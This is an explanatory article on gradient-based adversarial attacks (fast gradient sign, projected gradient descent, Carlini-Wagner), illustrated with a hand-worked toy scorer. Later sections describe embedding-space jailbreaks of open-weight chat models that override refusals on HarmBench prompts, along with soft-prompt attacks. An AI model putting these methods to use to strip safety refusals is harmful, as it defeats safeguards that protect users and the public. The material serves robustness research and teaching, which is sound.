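# Gradient-based adversarial attacks on language models: fast gradient sign, projected gradient descent, and Carlini and Wagner

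## Inputs, losses and gradients in a language model

A gradient-based adversarial attack uses calculus to find changes to an input that make a machine-learning model err. The attacker starts from the model's loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is, and calculates how fast the loss would rise or fall with each small change to the input. An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately changed so that a model gives an output its makers did not intend. The change is called the perturbation, written δ. Researchers developed the three classic methods (the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent, and the attack of Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner) in the 2010s, against programs that label images.

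Language models, the systems behind chatbots, take text instead of pixels as input, so the attack methods need some changes. This text includes the conversation so far. Wiping it between evaluations removes the numbers the model computed from it, but leaves the numbers that were there before, which an attacker may still be able to use.

### From a sentence to a loss

A language model given the unfinished sentence "The soup arrived cold and the review was" should predict "negative" as the next word. Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network whose steps Phuong and Hutter (2022) wrote out in full in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*. Before the network runs, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are common words and word fragments from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Fragments are a compromise between single characters, which make very long sequences,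 and whole words, which need an enormous list that still fails on any new word. *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) gives vocabulary sizes of 32,000 for Meta's Llama 2 and 201,088 for OpenAI's gpt-oss. A larger vocabulary compresses text better but needs a bigger table of embeddings, as Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Solar Open Technical Report*.

That table is where text turns into numbers. It holds one column per token, and the column is the token's embedding, the vector by which the model represents it. If x_t is the token at position t, the model looks up its column and, in the design that Phuong and Hutter describe, adds a second vector for the position:

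e_t = W_e[:, x_t] + W_p[:, t]

After the embedding lookup, the model computes with real numbers, so derivatives exist. The input to the lookup is a list of token labels, and the derivative with respect to a label is undefined.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) lists eight open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters; they have between 28 and 42 layers, and each token's vector has between 3,072 and 5,120 numbers. The main operation in a layer is attention, which lets one position draw on others. For the position at hand the model computes a query vector q, and for every position it may draw on, a key k_t and a value v_t. It then averages the values with weights

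α_t = exp(q·k_t / √d) / Σ_u exp(q·k_u / √d)

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. In models that generate text a mask removes all later tokens, so the vector at "was" can take in "cold" but the vector at "cold" cannot take in "was". A small network then transforms each position's vector separately, and the next layer begins.

People sometimes use "model state" to mean the weights, the context or the activations. The *weights* are the trained parameters, such as the embedding table and the matrices that produce queries, keys and values. They stay the same from one conversation to the next. The *context* is the text the model receives at one moment, including earlier turns. The *activations* are the intermediate values the model computes from one input. They include the attention cache, which holds the keys and values of earlier tokens so that the software doesn't have to recompute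 them as it generates text. Anyone with the weights and the context can recompute the activations.

At the end the model multiplies the last position's vector by another matrix and gets one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns scores s into probabilities, p_v = exp(s_v) / Σ_u exp(s_u), and the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right token y:

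L = −log p_y

Suppose the right answer, "negative", scores 2.0, "positive" scores 1.5, and every other token scores low enough to ignore. Then "negative" has a probability of about 0.62, and the loss is about 0.47. The margin is the score of the right answer minus the highest score of any wrong answer, which here is 0.5. An attack succeeds when the margin falls below zero, because a wrong answer then has the highest score. For an answer of several tokens, the loss is the sum of the losses for each token, each computed given the earlier tokens of the answer.

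### Two gradients of one loss

The loss L can be differentiated with respect to the weights θ or the input x. After each batch of examples, the training program computes ∇_θ L and takes a small step against it, θ ← θ − η∇_θ L, to reduce the loss on those examples. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and uses the input gradient, ∇_x L. In a language model, x here means the embeddings, because they are the first values the loss can be differentiated with respect to. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) wrote the loss as J(θ, x, y), with the weights and the input as separate arguments.

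Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, note that the attacker follows the steps of backpropagation, the standard training procedure, but differentiates with respect to the input instead of the model's weights. Backpropagation starts at the scores, where the derivative of the loss is p_y − 1 for the right token and p_v for any other. In the soup sentence, that is about −0.38 for "negative" and +0.38 for "positive". Backpropagation then applies the chain rule back through the layers to the embeddings. One forward pass and one backward pass give the whole input gradient, however many numbers the input has.

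The input gradient is much smaller than the gradient with respect to the weights. If each of the eight words in the soup sentence is one token, the input gradient in Llama-3.1-8B has 32,768 entries (4,096 per token), while the weight gradient has about eight billion. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe the weight gradient as often a thousand times larger; for a sentence this short, it is over two hundred thousand times larger. A training step also changes the model for everyone who uses it afterwards, whereas an attack on the input changes only the input.

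What the input gradient offers is a local forecast. For a small perturbation,

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + ∇_x L · δ

so the attacker can tell which directions raise the loss without trying them. For a larger δ the forecast may be wrong, and much of the difference between one attack and another lies in how it copes with that.

### The attacker's problem

Researchers studied misleading inputs before they used gradients to find them. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, cites work from 2004 on spam filters. In 2013 two groups independently used gradients to find such inputs, and one of them, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would give it a label of their choice while keeping every pixel value between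 0 and 1, and found one for every image they tried. On handwritten digits, changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1 still left 51 percent of the digits correctly labelled, so the direction of the change mattered far more than its size. Text is harder to attack this way because tokens are discrete, while pixel values are nearly continuous. An attacker usually loses little by rounding a pixel to one of the 256 brightness levels in an 8-bit image, but no token lies a hundredth of the way from "cold" to "warm". The embedding table contains at most a few hundred thousand points in a space of thousands of dimensions. A shifted embedding will almost always land between them, where, as *Elephant in the Room* (2020) notes, there need not be any valid word. Anyone who attacks text must therefore translate the change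 indicated by the gradient back into words.

Papernot and colleagues met this obstacle in 2016, with a film review classifier that had a vocabulary of 10,000 words. They could still make it mislabel all 2,000 of its training reviews by changing about 9 words in each, out of 71 on average. Five years later, attacks on text were still weaker than attacks on images. According to *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021), attacks on image models could reduce accuracy to zero on almost any task. Arguably the best existing attack on BERT, a widely used text model, did not use gradients and cut its accuracy at sorting news articles from 94.2 to 10.6 percent.

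An attack also needs a limit on the perturbation, because otherwise the attacker could change a classifier's output simply by replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. The permitted set contains the perturbations the attacker may use. For images, it is typically all δ with |δ_i| ≤ ε for every i, where ε is small enough that a person would hardly notice the change. The untargeted problem is then to maximize L(θ, x + δ, y) over the permitted set.

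The right limit is less clear for text. Guo and colleagues point out that inserting "not" into a sentence changes a single token but can reverse the meaning. A small edit may therefore change the right answer, in which case the model has made no mistake by changing its output. For chatbots, most researchers no longer require the change to be small. In *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) let the attacker choose one stretch of the prompt freely and keep the rest fixed. This is reasonable, since a harmful reply is harmful whatever the prompt looked like. But Rando and colleagues object that attacks and defences are hard to compare without a common limit. They seem right, since comparing two success rates means little if one attacker could swap a word and the other could write a page.

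An untargeted attack raises the loss on the right answer to produce any wrong one, while a targeted attack lowers the loss on a particular output z. The two differ mainly in the sign of the step. Attacks on chatbots are mostly targeted, because "any wrong answer" has no clear meaning when many replies would be acceptable. The usual target is the opening of a reply that agrees to a request the model ought to refuse. This target is an imperfect proxy for what the attacker wants, since a model can begin by agreeing and still give nothing useful.

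An attacker can compute gradients in the white-box setting, where they have the model's weights, but not in the black-box setting, where they can only send inputs and see outputs. NIST at one point defines white-box more broadly, as full knowledge of the system including its training data, but computing the input gradient does not require the training data. Geisler and colleagues say that their method needs the model's parameters and architecture, so attackers cannot apply it directly to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, whose weights are not public.

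### A scorer small enough to work by hand

Real embeddings have thousands of coordinates, which makes it hard to see what an attack is doing. So shrink the soup sentence. Let the attacker replace one word, "cold", and nothing else. Give that word an embedding of two numbers, and write δ = (δ1, δ2) for the shift away from it. In place of the rest of the model put a formula for the margin of "negative" over "positive":

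m(δ) = 0.5 − 0.6δ1 − 0.1δ2 + 0.5δ1δ2

With no change, the margin is 0.5, as before, and the answer is correct. The attacker wants to push the margin below zero. The coefficients 0.5, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.5 act as the weights. Training would adjust them while keeping the word fixed, whereas the attacker changes only δ.

The gradient of the margin is

∇m = (−0.6 + 0.5δ2, −0.1 + 0.5δ1)

which at the starting point is (−0.6, −0.1). Raising the first number by 0.1 therefore lowers the margin by 0.06, and raising the second by 0.1 lowers it by only 0.01. With just two possible answers the loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), which rises whenever the margin falls. Its gradient at the start is about (0.23, 0.04), exactly opposite in direction to the margin's, so it makes no difference here whether the attacker raises the loss or lowers the margin. The product term 0.5δ1δ2 is the one complication. Because of it the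 slopes change as the attacker moves, and once δ1 passes 0.2, raising δ2 helps the scorer instead of the attacker.

Suppose the vocabulary contains only four replacements for "cold", and a human reader would still call the review negative with any of them. The answer "positive" is then an error for all four.

| Word | δ1 | δ2 | Margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | negative |
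| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.24 | negative |
| B | 0.9 | −0.6 | −0.25 | positive |
| C | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0.65 | negative |
| D | 0.6 | 0 | 0.14 | negative |

Only B fools the scorer, with a sum of 0.5 − 0.54 + 0.06 − 0.27 = −0.25. The example has two possible permitted sets. The first is a square of all shifts with both coordinates within some ε of zero, as for pixels. With ε = 0.9, it contains all four words and infinitely many points that belong to no word. The second contains just the four words, and an attacker who must submit text can use only these.

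An attacker choosing among four words can try each one. But Llama 2's vocabulary gives 32,000 candidates for a single position and more than 10^90 combinations for a sequence of twenty tokens.

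## Fast gradient sign and projected gradient descent

The word scorer has only two coordinates and a short formula, so an attacker could find the best shift on paper. A real model has tens of thousands of input coordinates and no formula that anyone could solve, so the attacker has to use gradients. The method that needs the least computation is to compute the gradient once, at the original input, and use it to move the input as far as the permitted set allows.

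### The fast gradient sign step

Write g for the input gradient ∇_x L, so that the local forecast for the rise in the loss is g · δ. Suppose this forecast were exact across the whole permitted set, and each coordinate may change by at most ε. The attacker's problem is then to

maximize Σ_i g_i δ_i, subject to |δ_i| ≤ ε for every i

No term in the sum mixes two coordinates, so the attacker can settle each δ_i separately. If g_i is positive, the best choice is +ε, and if g_i is negative, it is −ε. All the choices together give

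δ = ε · sign(g)

and the loss should rise by ε Σ_i |g_i|. This is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues. It throws away the sizes of the slopes, so a coordinate with a slope of 0.6 moves exactly as far as one with a slope of 0.1. Under the linear assumption that costs nothing, because moving one coordinate doesn't use up the allowance of any other. In a targeted attack, the attacker subtracts the step instead of adding it.

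Since the predicted rise is a sum over all coordinates, many tiny changes can have a large total effect. The eight-token soup sentence has 32,768 input numbers in Llama-3.1-8B. If every slope is about 0.001 in size and ε is 0.01, each coordinate adds only 0.00001 to the loss, but together they add about 0.33. If the signs were random, most of the contributions would cancel, and the loss would typically change by about 0.002 in either direction. This is why random noise does much less harm than a perturbation of the same size that follows the gradient.

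For some simple models, the step is optimal. In logistic regression, the loss depends on the input only through a weighted sum, so no other perturbation within the limit increases the loss more. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6 percent on ordinary images and 99 percent after a sign step with ε = 0.25, on pixel values from 0 to 1. A neural network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4 percent of images after the same step, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent. The researchers concluded that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models.

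Later evidence has weakened that explanation. Many networks divide the input space into regions, and within each region the output is a linear function of the input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its sign-step version usually lie in different regions, and that the network is less linear along the sign-step direction than along a random one. This contradicts the assumption behind the explanation, but the attack can still work, because crossing many region boundaries defeats it only if the slopes change enough to cancel the rise in the loss.

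In the word scorer they do change enough. With ε = 1, both slopes of the loss at the starting point are positive, so the sign step goes to (1, 1). The linear forecast of the margin there is 0.5 − 0.6 − 0.1 = −0.2, which would be a success. The true margin is 0.3, because the product term adds 0.5, and the scorer still outputs "negative". Raising δ2 lowers the margin slightly at the starting point, but once δ1 has reached 1, raising δ2 from 0 to 1 adds 0.4 to the margin. Moving only the first coordinate would have succeeded, with a margin of −0.1.

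### Limiting the length instead

The case for limiting each coordinate is weaker for embeddings than for pixels, because nobody sees the coordinates of an embedding. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, limited the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation instead, ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ_i δ_i²) ≤ ε. All coordinates now draw on one allowance. The product g · δ equals the length of g times the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between them, so it is largest when δ points along g and uses the full length:

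δ = ε · g / ‖g‖₂

The predicted rise is ε‖g‖₂. Miyato and colleagues joined the embeddings of all the words in a review into one vector and computed a single step, so the words with the largest gradients move the most, whereas the sign step moves every coordinate of every word equally far. They also rescaled the embeddings to a fixed mean and variance so that the model couldn't make a perturbation of length ε insignificant by learning very large embeddings.

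In the word scorer, a step of length 1 along the gradient goes to about (0.99, 0.16), where the margin is −0.03. This step barely succeeds, while the sign step failed despite being 1.41 long. The Euclidean step does better because it moves almost entirely along the coordinate with the steep slope.

Miyato and colleagues used their perturbations only to make a classifier more accurate on ordinary text. They did not consider them a realistic threat, because a shifted embedding does not correspond to any word and they presumed that an adversary would have no access to the embedding layer. That presumption was reasonable in 2016, but it is false for any model whose weights are public.

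### Projected gradient descent

Both formulas rely on a gradient measured at a single point. A natural remedy is to take a small step, measure the gradient again and continue, which is what projected gradient descent does. The version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard repeats the update

δ ← Π( δ + α · sign(∇_x L(θ, x + δ, y)) )

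Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which replaces a point outside the permitted set with the nearest point inside it. If the limit applies to each coordinate, projection sets any value above ε to ε and any value below −ε to −ε. If the limit applies to the Euclidean length, projection shortens any perturbation longer than ε to length ε without changing its direction. The method is called "descent" because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative. The fast gradient sign method is the special case that takes one step of size ε from δ = 0.

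Each step takes one forward and one backward pass. The attacker's program stores δ between steps and starts each step with the same prompt plus the current δ.

The four steps below attack the word scorer with ε = 1 and α = 0.5. The slopes are of the margin, so the attacker moves each coordinate against the sign of its slope.

| Step | Slopes before the step | Unprojected point | After projection | Margin |
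|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−0.6, −0.1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.275 |
| 2 | (−0.35, 0.15) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | −0.1 |
| 3 | (−0.6, 0.4) | (1.5, −0.5) | (1, −0.5) | −0.3 |
| 4 | (−0.85, 0.4) | (1.5, −1) | (1, −1) | −0.5 |

The first step goes in the same direction as the failed jump but only half as far. The slope for δ2 is −0.1 + 0.5δ1, so it changes from −0.1 to 0.15 when δ1 reaches 0.5. The second step therefore moves δ2 in the opposite direction, and the attack succeeds. Projection first acts at the third step, when it brings δ1 back from 1.5, outside the square, to 1, while δ2 continues downward. A fifth step would change nothing, since it would move both coordinates outside the square and projection would return them to (1, −1).

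No point in the square has a lower margin than (1, −1). The margin is linear in each coordinate when the other is fixed, so its lowest value must be at a corner, and at the other three corners it is 0.3, 0.5 and 1.7. This check isn't available for a real network, so the attacker can't tell whether the permitted set contains a better point.

### Random starts

If the square is slightly larger, with ε = 1.5, the attack on the word scorer can get stuck at a local minimum. Starting from the original word, steps of 0.5 now end at (1.5, −1.5), where the margin is −1.375. If the attack instead starts at (−0.5, 1.4), lowering δ1 reduces the margin because δ2 is above 1.2, and raising δ2 reduces it because δ1 is below 0.2. The attack moves to (−1, 1.5), then to (−1.5, 1.5), and stays there. The margin at that corner is 0.125, so the attack fails, although it would have succeeded at (1.5, −1.5).

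An attacker cannot know in advance which starting points will get the attack stuck, so attackers usually run it several times from random points in the permitted set and keep the best result. According to *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), random starts help most against models trained to resist attack, because they let the attack explore more of the input space.

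How much this matters depends on how much the end points differ. Mądry and colleagues ran the attack on image classifiers from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The loss rose quickly and then levelled off. The end points were about as far apart as random points would be, so the perturbations were different, but their losses were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. Some perturbations even pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, so a single step along that gradient would not reach them.

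Restarts still found some extra errors. Mądry and colleagues trained a digit classifier against their own attack. Its accuracy was 98.8 percent on ordinary images, 95.6 percent after a single sign step, and 93.2 percent after 40 projected steps. Keeping the most damaging of 20 such runs lowered accuracy to 90.4 percent, and increasing each run to 100 steps lowered it to 89.3 percent. A classifier for small colour photographs, trained in the same way, had 56.1 percent accuracy after one sign step and 45.8 percent after 20 projected steps. The gap between one step and many can be much smaller when ε is small because, as Mądry and colleagues observed, the loss is then often close enough to linear for one step to find nearly the same perturbation.

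From the similar losses they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better points than projected gradient descent does. Two years later Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, built an attack that often did. It starts from an input that the model already gets wrong, far from the original, and uses gradients to follow the boundary between right and wrong answers back towards the original. On the photograph classifier the two attacks were practically equal, with 57.1 percent accuracy left by projected gradient descent and 57.0 percent by the new attack. On the digit classifier the figures were 60.1 and 49.1 percent, and on a standard network for large photographs they were 51.0 and 37.0 percent. (The limits on the perturbation differed from those of Mądry and colleagues, so the two sets of accuracies are not comparable.)

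The conjecture therefore seems to hold for some models and not for others. According to Brendel and colleagues, projected gradient descent can fail because of poorly chosen settings, too few steps, or a model whose gradients carry little useful information. A successful attack proves that an adversarial input exists, since anyone can run the model on that input and check, but a failed attack may reflect only the attacker's settings.

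### Results on chat models

Both methods work unchanged on a language model if the attacker can feed it embeddings directly. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!*, ran projected gradient descent on BERT's token embeddings, starting from random noise and limiting the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. They argued that taking several small steps is particularly useful for text, because the steps can add up until the embedding represents a different word. A single small step may not move the embedding far enough, and a single large step relies on a linear approximation of the loss that is no longer accurate at that distance.

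*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) attacked three small open-weight chatbots released between 2023 and 2025. The prompts came from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests for testing whether models refuse. The test for each model used only those of 320 prompts that the model refused before any attack, which left 294 for Qwen2.5-3B and 280 for Llama-2-7B. The attack shifted the prompt's embeddings, within a limit, to raise the model's score for a chosen target output. It counted as a success if the model then produced a harmful response instead of a refusal. The table gives the success rates in percent, with 95 percent intervals in brackets.

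| Model | One sign step | 2 projected steps | 5 projected steps | 10 projected steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24.5 (19.7–29.3) | 31.0 (25.9–36.4) | 59.9 (54.1–65.4) | 72.1 (67.0–77.2) |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6 (9.0–16.5) | 16.5 (12.3–20.7) | 32.4 (27.2–37.9) | 35.6 (30.4–41.1) |
| Llama-2-7B | 18.6 (14.3–23.2) | 39.3 (33.6–45.0) | 41.4 (35.7–47.1) | 49.3 (43.6–55.0) |

Ten steps beat one by a wide margin on every model. On Llama-2-7B the second step accounts for most of the improvement, while on the two Qwen models the largest gain comes between two steps and five. The intervals come from resampling the prompts, so they show how much the rates might vary with different prompts but do not account for mistakes in judging the replies. Ciosek and colleagues say they used HarmBench's own judge for their tests on tokens, but do not say so for these.

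The rates above may also be too low. They come from attacks that use exact gradients, but the team chose the perturbation limits to suit the work's main subject, a faster attack that predicts gradients instead of computing them. Attacks with exact gradients might do better with limits chosen for them.

Results on a second set of harmful prompts, JailbreakBench, were similar overall, but the intervals were much wider because there were only 50 prompts per model. Ten steps succeeded on 60 percent of the prompts with Qwen2.5-3B, 30 percent with Qwen3-4B and 26 percent with Llama-2-7B. On Qwen2.5-3B, two steps succeeded less often than one, at 10 percent against 22 percent. This may be chance, or two steps may have been too few to reach the edge of the permitted set, since the team tuned the step size for runs of five steps.

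Ciosek and colleagues also tried the two other single steps on the HarmBench prompts. Starting the sign step at a random point made little or no difference, with success rates of 22.8, 11.0 and 18.6 percent for the models in the order of the table. The Euclidean step did worse than the sign step, at 6.1, 9.7 and 10.0 percent, whereas it did better in the word scorer. But these figures don't show that one formula is better, because the sign step had a limit on each coordinate and the Euclidean step had a limit on length, and there is no obvious way to make the two limits equal.

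More steps also take more time. On Qwen3-4B, the single-step attack processed about five prompts per second, while the ten-step attack processed one every two seconds. The single step therefore produced more successes per second (0.65 against 0.18), even though it failed on most prompts. An attacker who needs an answer to one particular request would use ten steps, but someone who wants many adversarial inputs, for instance to train a model on, might well prefer the single step.

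Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, removed the limit on the perturbation, so they needed no projection. They kept the embeddings of the harmful request fixed, added new embeddings after it, and updated these with repeated sign steps to make the model begin its reply by agreeing. The sign step was the most stable of five ways to use the gradient. With a separate attack for each request, they reached a success rate of 100 percent on every model except Vicuna, where attacks with a single added embedding reached 99.4 percent.

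This success rate is much easier to achieve than the one in the table. Schwinn and colleagues searched the replies for stock phrases of refusal and counted a request as broken if any reply during the attack contained none. They acknowledge that a nonsensical reply can also count as a success. In one case, counting every attempt instead of only the first reply that began by agreeing raised the rate from 68.5 to 100 percent. So the higher figures come partly from removing the limit and partly from looser counting.

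### What an attack on embeddings shows

When such an attack succeeds, it shows that the model's weights can produce the harmful answer and that its refusal depends on features of the input that a numerical shift can remove. Schwinn and colleagues present their attack as a tool for investigating what a model can still produce. They tested it on a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books, and recovered significantly more of the supposedly deleted facts than by asking directly. The attack aimed for openings for the reply that did not contain the answers, so the facts must still have been in the weights. Asking the same question many times, with a well-chosen amount of randomness in the replies, also worked surprisingly well and required no gradients.

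The attack is also a real threat when a model's weights are public, because anyone running the model on their own computer can feed it any vectors they like, without finding words that match them. They could also retrain the model to stop refusing, but Schwinn and colleagues found that the embedding attack took less computation and succeeded at least as often.

None of this shows that any typed text would have the same effect. Most chatbots that companies offer online accept only text. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) adds that each model has its own embedding space, so a shift computed on one model cannot simply be applied to another. Ciosek and colleagues say their perturbations are not attacks that anyone could carry out directly with tokens.

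The distances between words explain why. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measured how far each of the 30,522 tokens in BERT-tiny, a very small version of BERT, lies from its nearest neighbour, counting only the coordinate that differs most. The median distance was 0.106, and the closest pair of tokens was 0.030 apart. The perturbations it studied changed each coordinate by at most 0.001 or 0.002, too little to turn one token into another. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) replaced each shifted embedding with the most similar token and got the original tokens back, even though the shifts could substantially change the model's internal representations. If an attack on a chatbot stays this close to the prompt, rounding it to text gives back the prompt that the model already refused.

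Larger perturbations can reach other words, but rounding them to real tokens tends to destroy the effect. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) trained single adversarial embeddings and then replaced each with its nearest real token. The distance to that token was often larger than the error the attack could tolerate. The paper also tested points on the line between two working embeddings, in case one lay close enough to a useful token, but rounding consistently failed there too.

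The word scorer shows the same problem. Suppose the attacker stops at (1, 0), the first point where the attack succeeds. The nearest word is D, at (0.6, 0). Its margin is 0.14, so the scorer still outputs "negative", although word B would have changed the output.

A proof that no perturbation in a permitted set fools the model would carry over to text more easily than a successful attack does, because it would cover every word in the set. The square with ε = 0.9 contains all four replacement words, so a proof for that square would cover all of them. A proof for a limit of 0.001 in BERT-tiny would not cover any word swaps, because the set around each word contains no other word. A failed run of projected gradient descent does not prove that the model is safe from every perturbation in the set, whatever the set's size, because the run may have got stuck at a point like (−1.5, 1.5).

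## The Carlini and Wagner method: the smallest change, and the choice of loss

Fast gradient sign and projected gradient descent both look for the most damaging perturbation in a given permitted set. An attacker can instead look for the smallest perturbation that succeeds. In the word scorer, projected gradient descent finished at (1, −1), a shift of length 1.41 with a margin of −0.5. A margin just below zero would have been enough, so the shift was larger than necessary.

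Szegedy and colleagues posed the problem this way in 2013. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, developed the version now named after them to test defensive distillation, a defence that seemed at the time to stop nearly every known attack.

### The objective

Their attack is targeted: it looks for the shortest δ that makes the model output a chosen label t. Gradient methods cannot use that condition as it stands, because a label either changes or does not, and so gives no slope to follow. Carlini and Wagner replaced it with a function f that is zero or less exactly when the attack has succeeded, and added this to the squared length as a penalty:

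minimize ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

f(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} s_i(x′) − s_t(x′), −κ )

Here s_i is the model's score for label i before the softmax. The difference inside f is the highest score among the other labels minus the target's score. The constant c sets the weight of success relative to the length of the change, and κ sets how much confidence in the target the attacker requires. With κ = 0, f is positive while another label scores higher than the target, and zero otherwise.

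The word scorer has only two answers, so this lead is the margin m, and the attacker minimizes δ1² + δ2² + c · max(m(δ), 0). The table gives the exact minimum for several values of c.

| c | Minimum | Length | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.15, 0.01) | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| 1 | (0.31, −0.03) | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 1.5 | (0.49, −0.11) | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 2 | (0.72, −0.26) | 0.77 | 0 |
| 3 | (0.72, −0.26) | 0.77 | 0 |

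With c = 0.5 the length term dominates, the word hardly moves, and the attack fails. Once c passes about 1.98, the minimum lies on the boundary between the two answers, at (0.72, −0.26). No shorter shift brings the margin to zero, and this one is a little over half as long as the endpoint of projected gradient descent. (Strictly, a margin of zero is a tie, which the smallest further push breaks.)

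The last two rows are identical because f is clipped at zero. Without the clipping, the attack would keep lowering the margin after it had succeeded, and with c = 3 it would end at (1.8, −1.2), which has length 2.16.

### Searching for c

Although every c above 1.98 has the same minimum, a very large c can be a poor choice because a real attack descends in steps and rarely lands exactly on the minimum. When c is large, the first steps depend almost entirely on the loss, not the length. In the word scorer, with c = 10 and a step size of 0.1, ordinary gradient descent reaches (1.03, −0.12) after two steps, well past the boundary. The length term then pulls the shift back until the margin is positive again, and the attack keeps crossing the boundary without settling.

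Carlini and Wagner saw the same thing on handwritten digits when they tried values of c from 0.01 to 100. The attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1, and always succeeded when c was above 1, but with larger perturbations. They settled on the smallest c that works. In 70 percent of cases this gave a perturbation within 5 percent of the best they could find, and in 98 percent of cases within 30 percent. Binary search finds this c by raising it after a failure and lowering it after a success.

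This takes a lot of computation. To compare loss functions, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c per image and took 10,000 gradient steps for each, whereas the fast gradient sign method takes one. They report that their attacks are 10 to 100 times slower than most earlier ones, but take no more than a few minutes per image. They also suggest trying several random starting points, drawn from a ball around the original whose radius is the length of the best perturbation so far. Every run works from the same original input, and the attacker's program carries only the current c and the best δ from one run to the next.

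### Keeping pixels in range

A pixel value must stay between 0 and 1. Projection can enforce this, but it works badly with optimizers that carry momentum from earlier steps, because it moves the input to a place the optimizer did not expect. Carlini and Wagner instead wrote each pixel of the changed image as

x_i + δ_i = ½(tanh(w_i) + 1)

and ran the descent on w. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, every w gives a valid pixel. The precaution made little difference with the loss they chose: on the digits, the average distortion was 3.47 with the change of variables and 3.41 with plain projection.

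An attack on embeddings can omit the tanh change of variables, because an embedding's coordinates have no fixed range and the model can compute with any real number. An attacker who must submit text is restricted to the very few vectors that correspond to words, and a change of variables applied to each coordinate separately cannot express that restriction.

The method reached every target label that Carlini and Wagner tried on three collections of images. On large photographs, where any wrong label counted as success, its perturbations had an average length of 0.32, compared with 0.91 for an earlier attack called Deepfool. Carlini and Wagner also built a version that minimises the largest change to any coordinate, but its improvement over earlier attacks was smaller. On small colour photographs with a random target, this version needed a change of 0.013 per coordinate, compared with 0.014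 for repeated sign steps. Both always succeeded, while a single sign step reached the target 51 percent of the time.

### Asking for more confidence

Almost any further change to an input exactly on the boundary can undo the attack. Setting κ above zero makes the optimizer continue until the target leads by κ.

In the word scorer, the nearest word to (0.72, −0.26) is D, which does not fool the scorer. If the attacker sets κ = 0.1, the shortest solution moves to about (0.83, −0.34), with a length of 0.89, and the nearest word becomes B, which does fool the scorer. So an attacker who has to round the result to a word may do better with a slightly longer shift. Carlini and Wagner had a milder version of this problem with images, where rounding pixels to 256 brightness levels slightly weakened their very small perturbations. They corrected this by adjusting one pixel at a time, which never failed.

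Higher confidence also makes an adversarial input more likely to fool a second model. Carlini and Wagner trained two digit classifiers, each on half of the training images, and attacked one of them. The share of adversarial images that also fooled the other rose steadily as κ went from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100 percent. κ is measured in units of the model's scores, so these values don't carry over to a model whose scores have a different scale.

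### Why the margin keeps its slope

Carlini and Wagner's f uses scores, while cross-entropy uses probabilities. With two answers, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss on the right answer is

∇L = −∇m / (1 + e^m)

The factor 1/(1 + e^m) shrinks as the model becomes more confident. It is 0.38 at a margin of 0.5, 0.007 at 5, and about 0.000000002 at 20. At a margin of 20, a program using 32-bit numbers rounds the probability of the right answer to exactly 1, so the derivative p_y − 1 becomes 0. Even the fast gradient sign method, which ignores the sizes of slopes, cannot use a slope of zero. The margin's gradient doesn't contain this factor, so it remains usable however confident the model is.

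That argument concerns an attack that raises the loss on the right answer. A targeted cross-entropy attack lowers the loss on a target, −log p_t. The derivative of this loss with respect to the target's score is p_t − 1, which is close to −1 while the target is unlikely, so in exact arithmetic the attack starts with a large gradient. It can still fail on a computer, because a program that computes p_t before taking the logarithm may round it to 0 and lose the gradient.

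Carlini and Wagner compared seven loss functions on images of handwritten digits. With random targets and the change of variables, attacks using cross-entropy always succeeded, but their average distortion was 4.35, compared with 3.47 for the clipped margin of scores. When the clipped margin was computed from probabilities instead, the attack succeeded only 44 percent of the time. Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy the worst of the seven, which is hard to reconcile with its perfect success rate.

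Carlini and Wagner's explanation is that if the slope is tiny near the original image, c must be enormous before the attack moves at all, and it is then far too large once the slope increases. For a loss based directly on the target's probability, they needed an average c of a million. They explain the cross-entropy result in the same way, but the derivative above supports that part less well.

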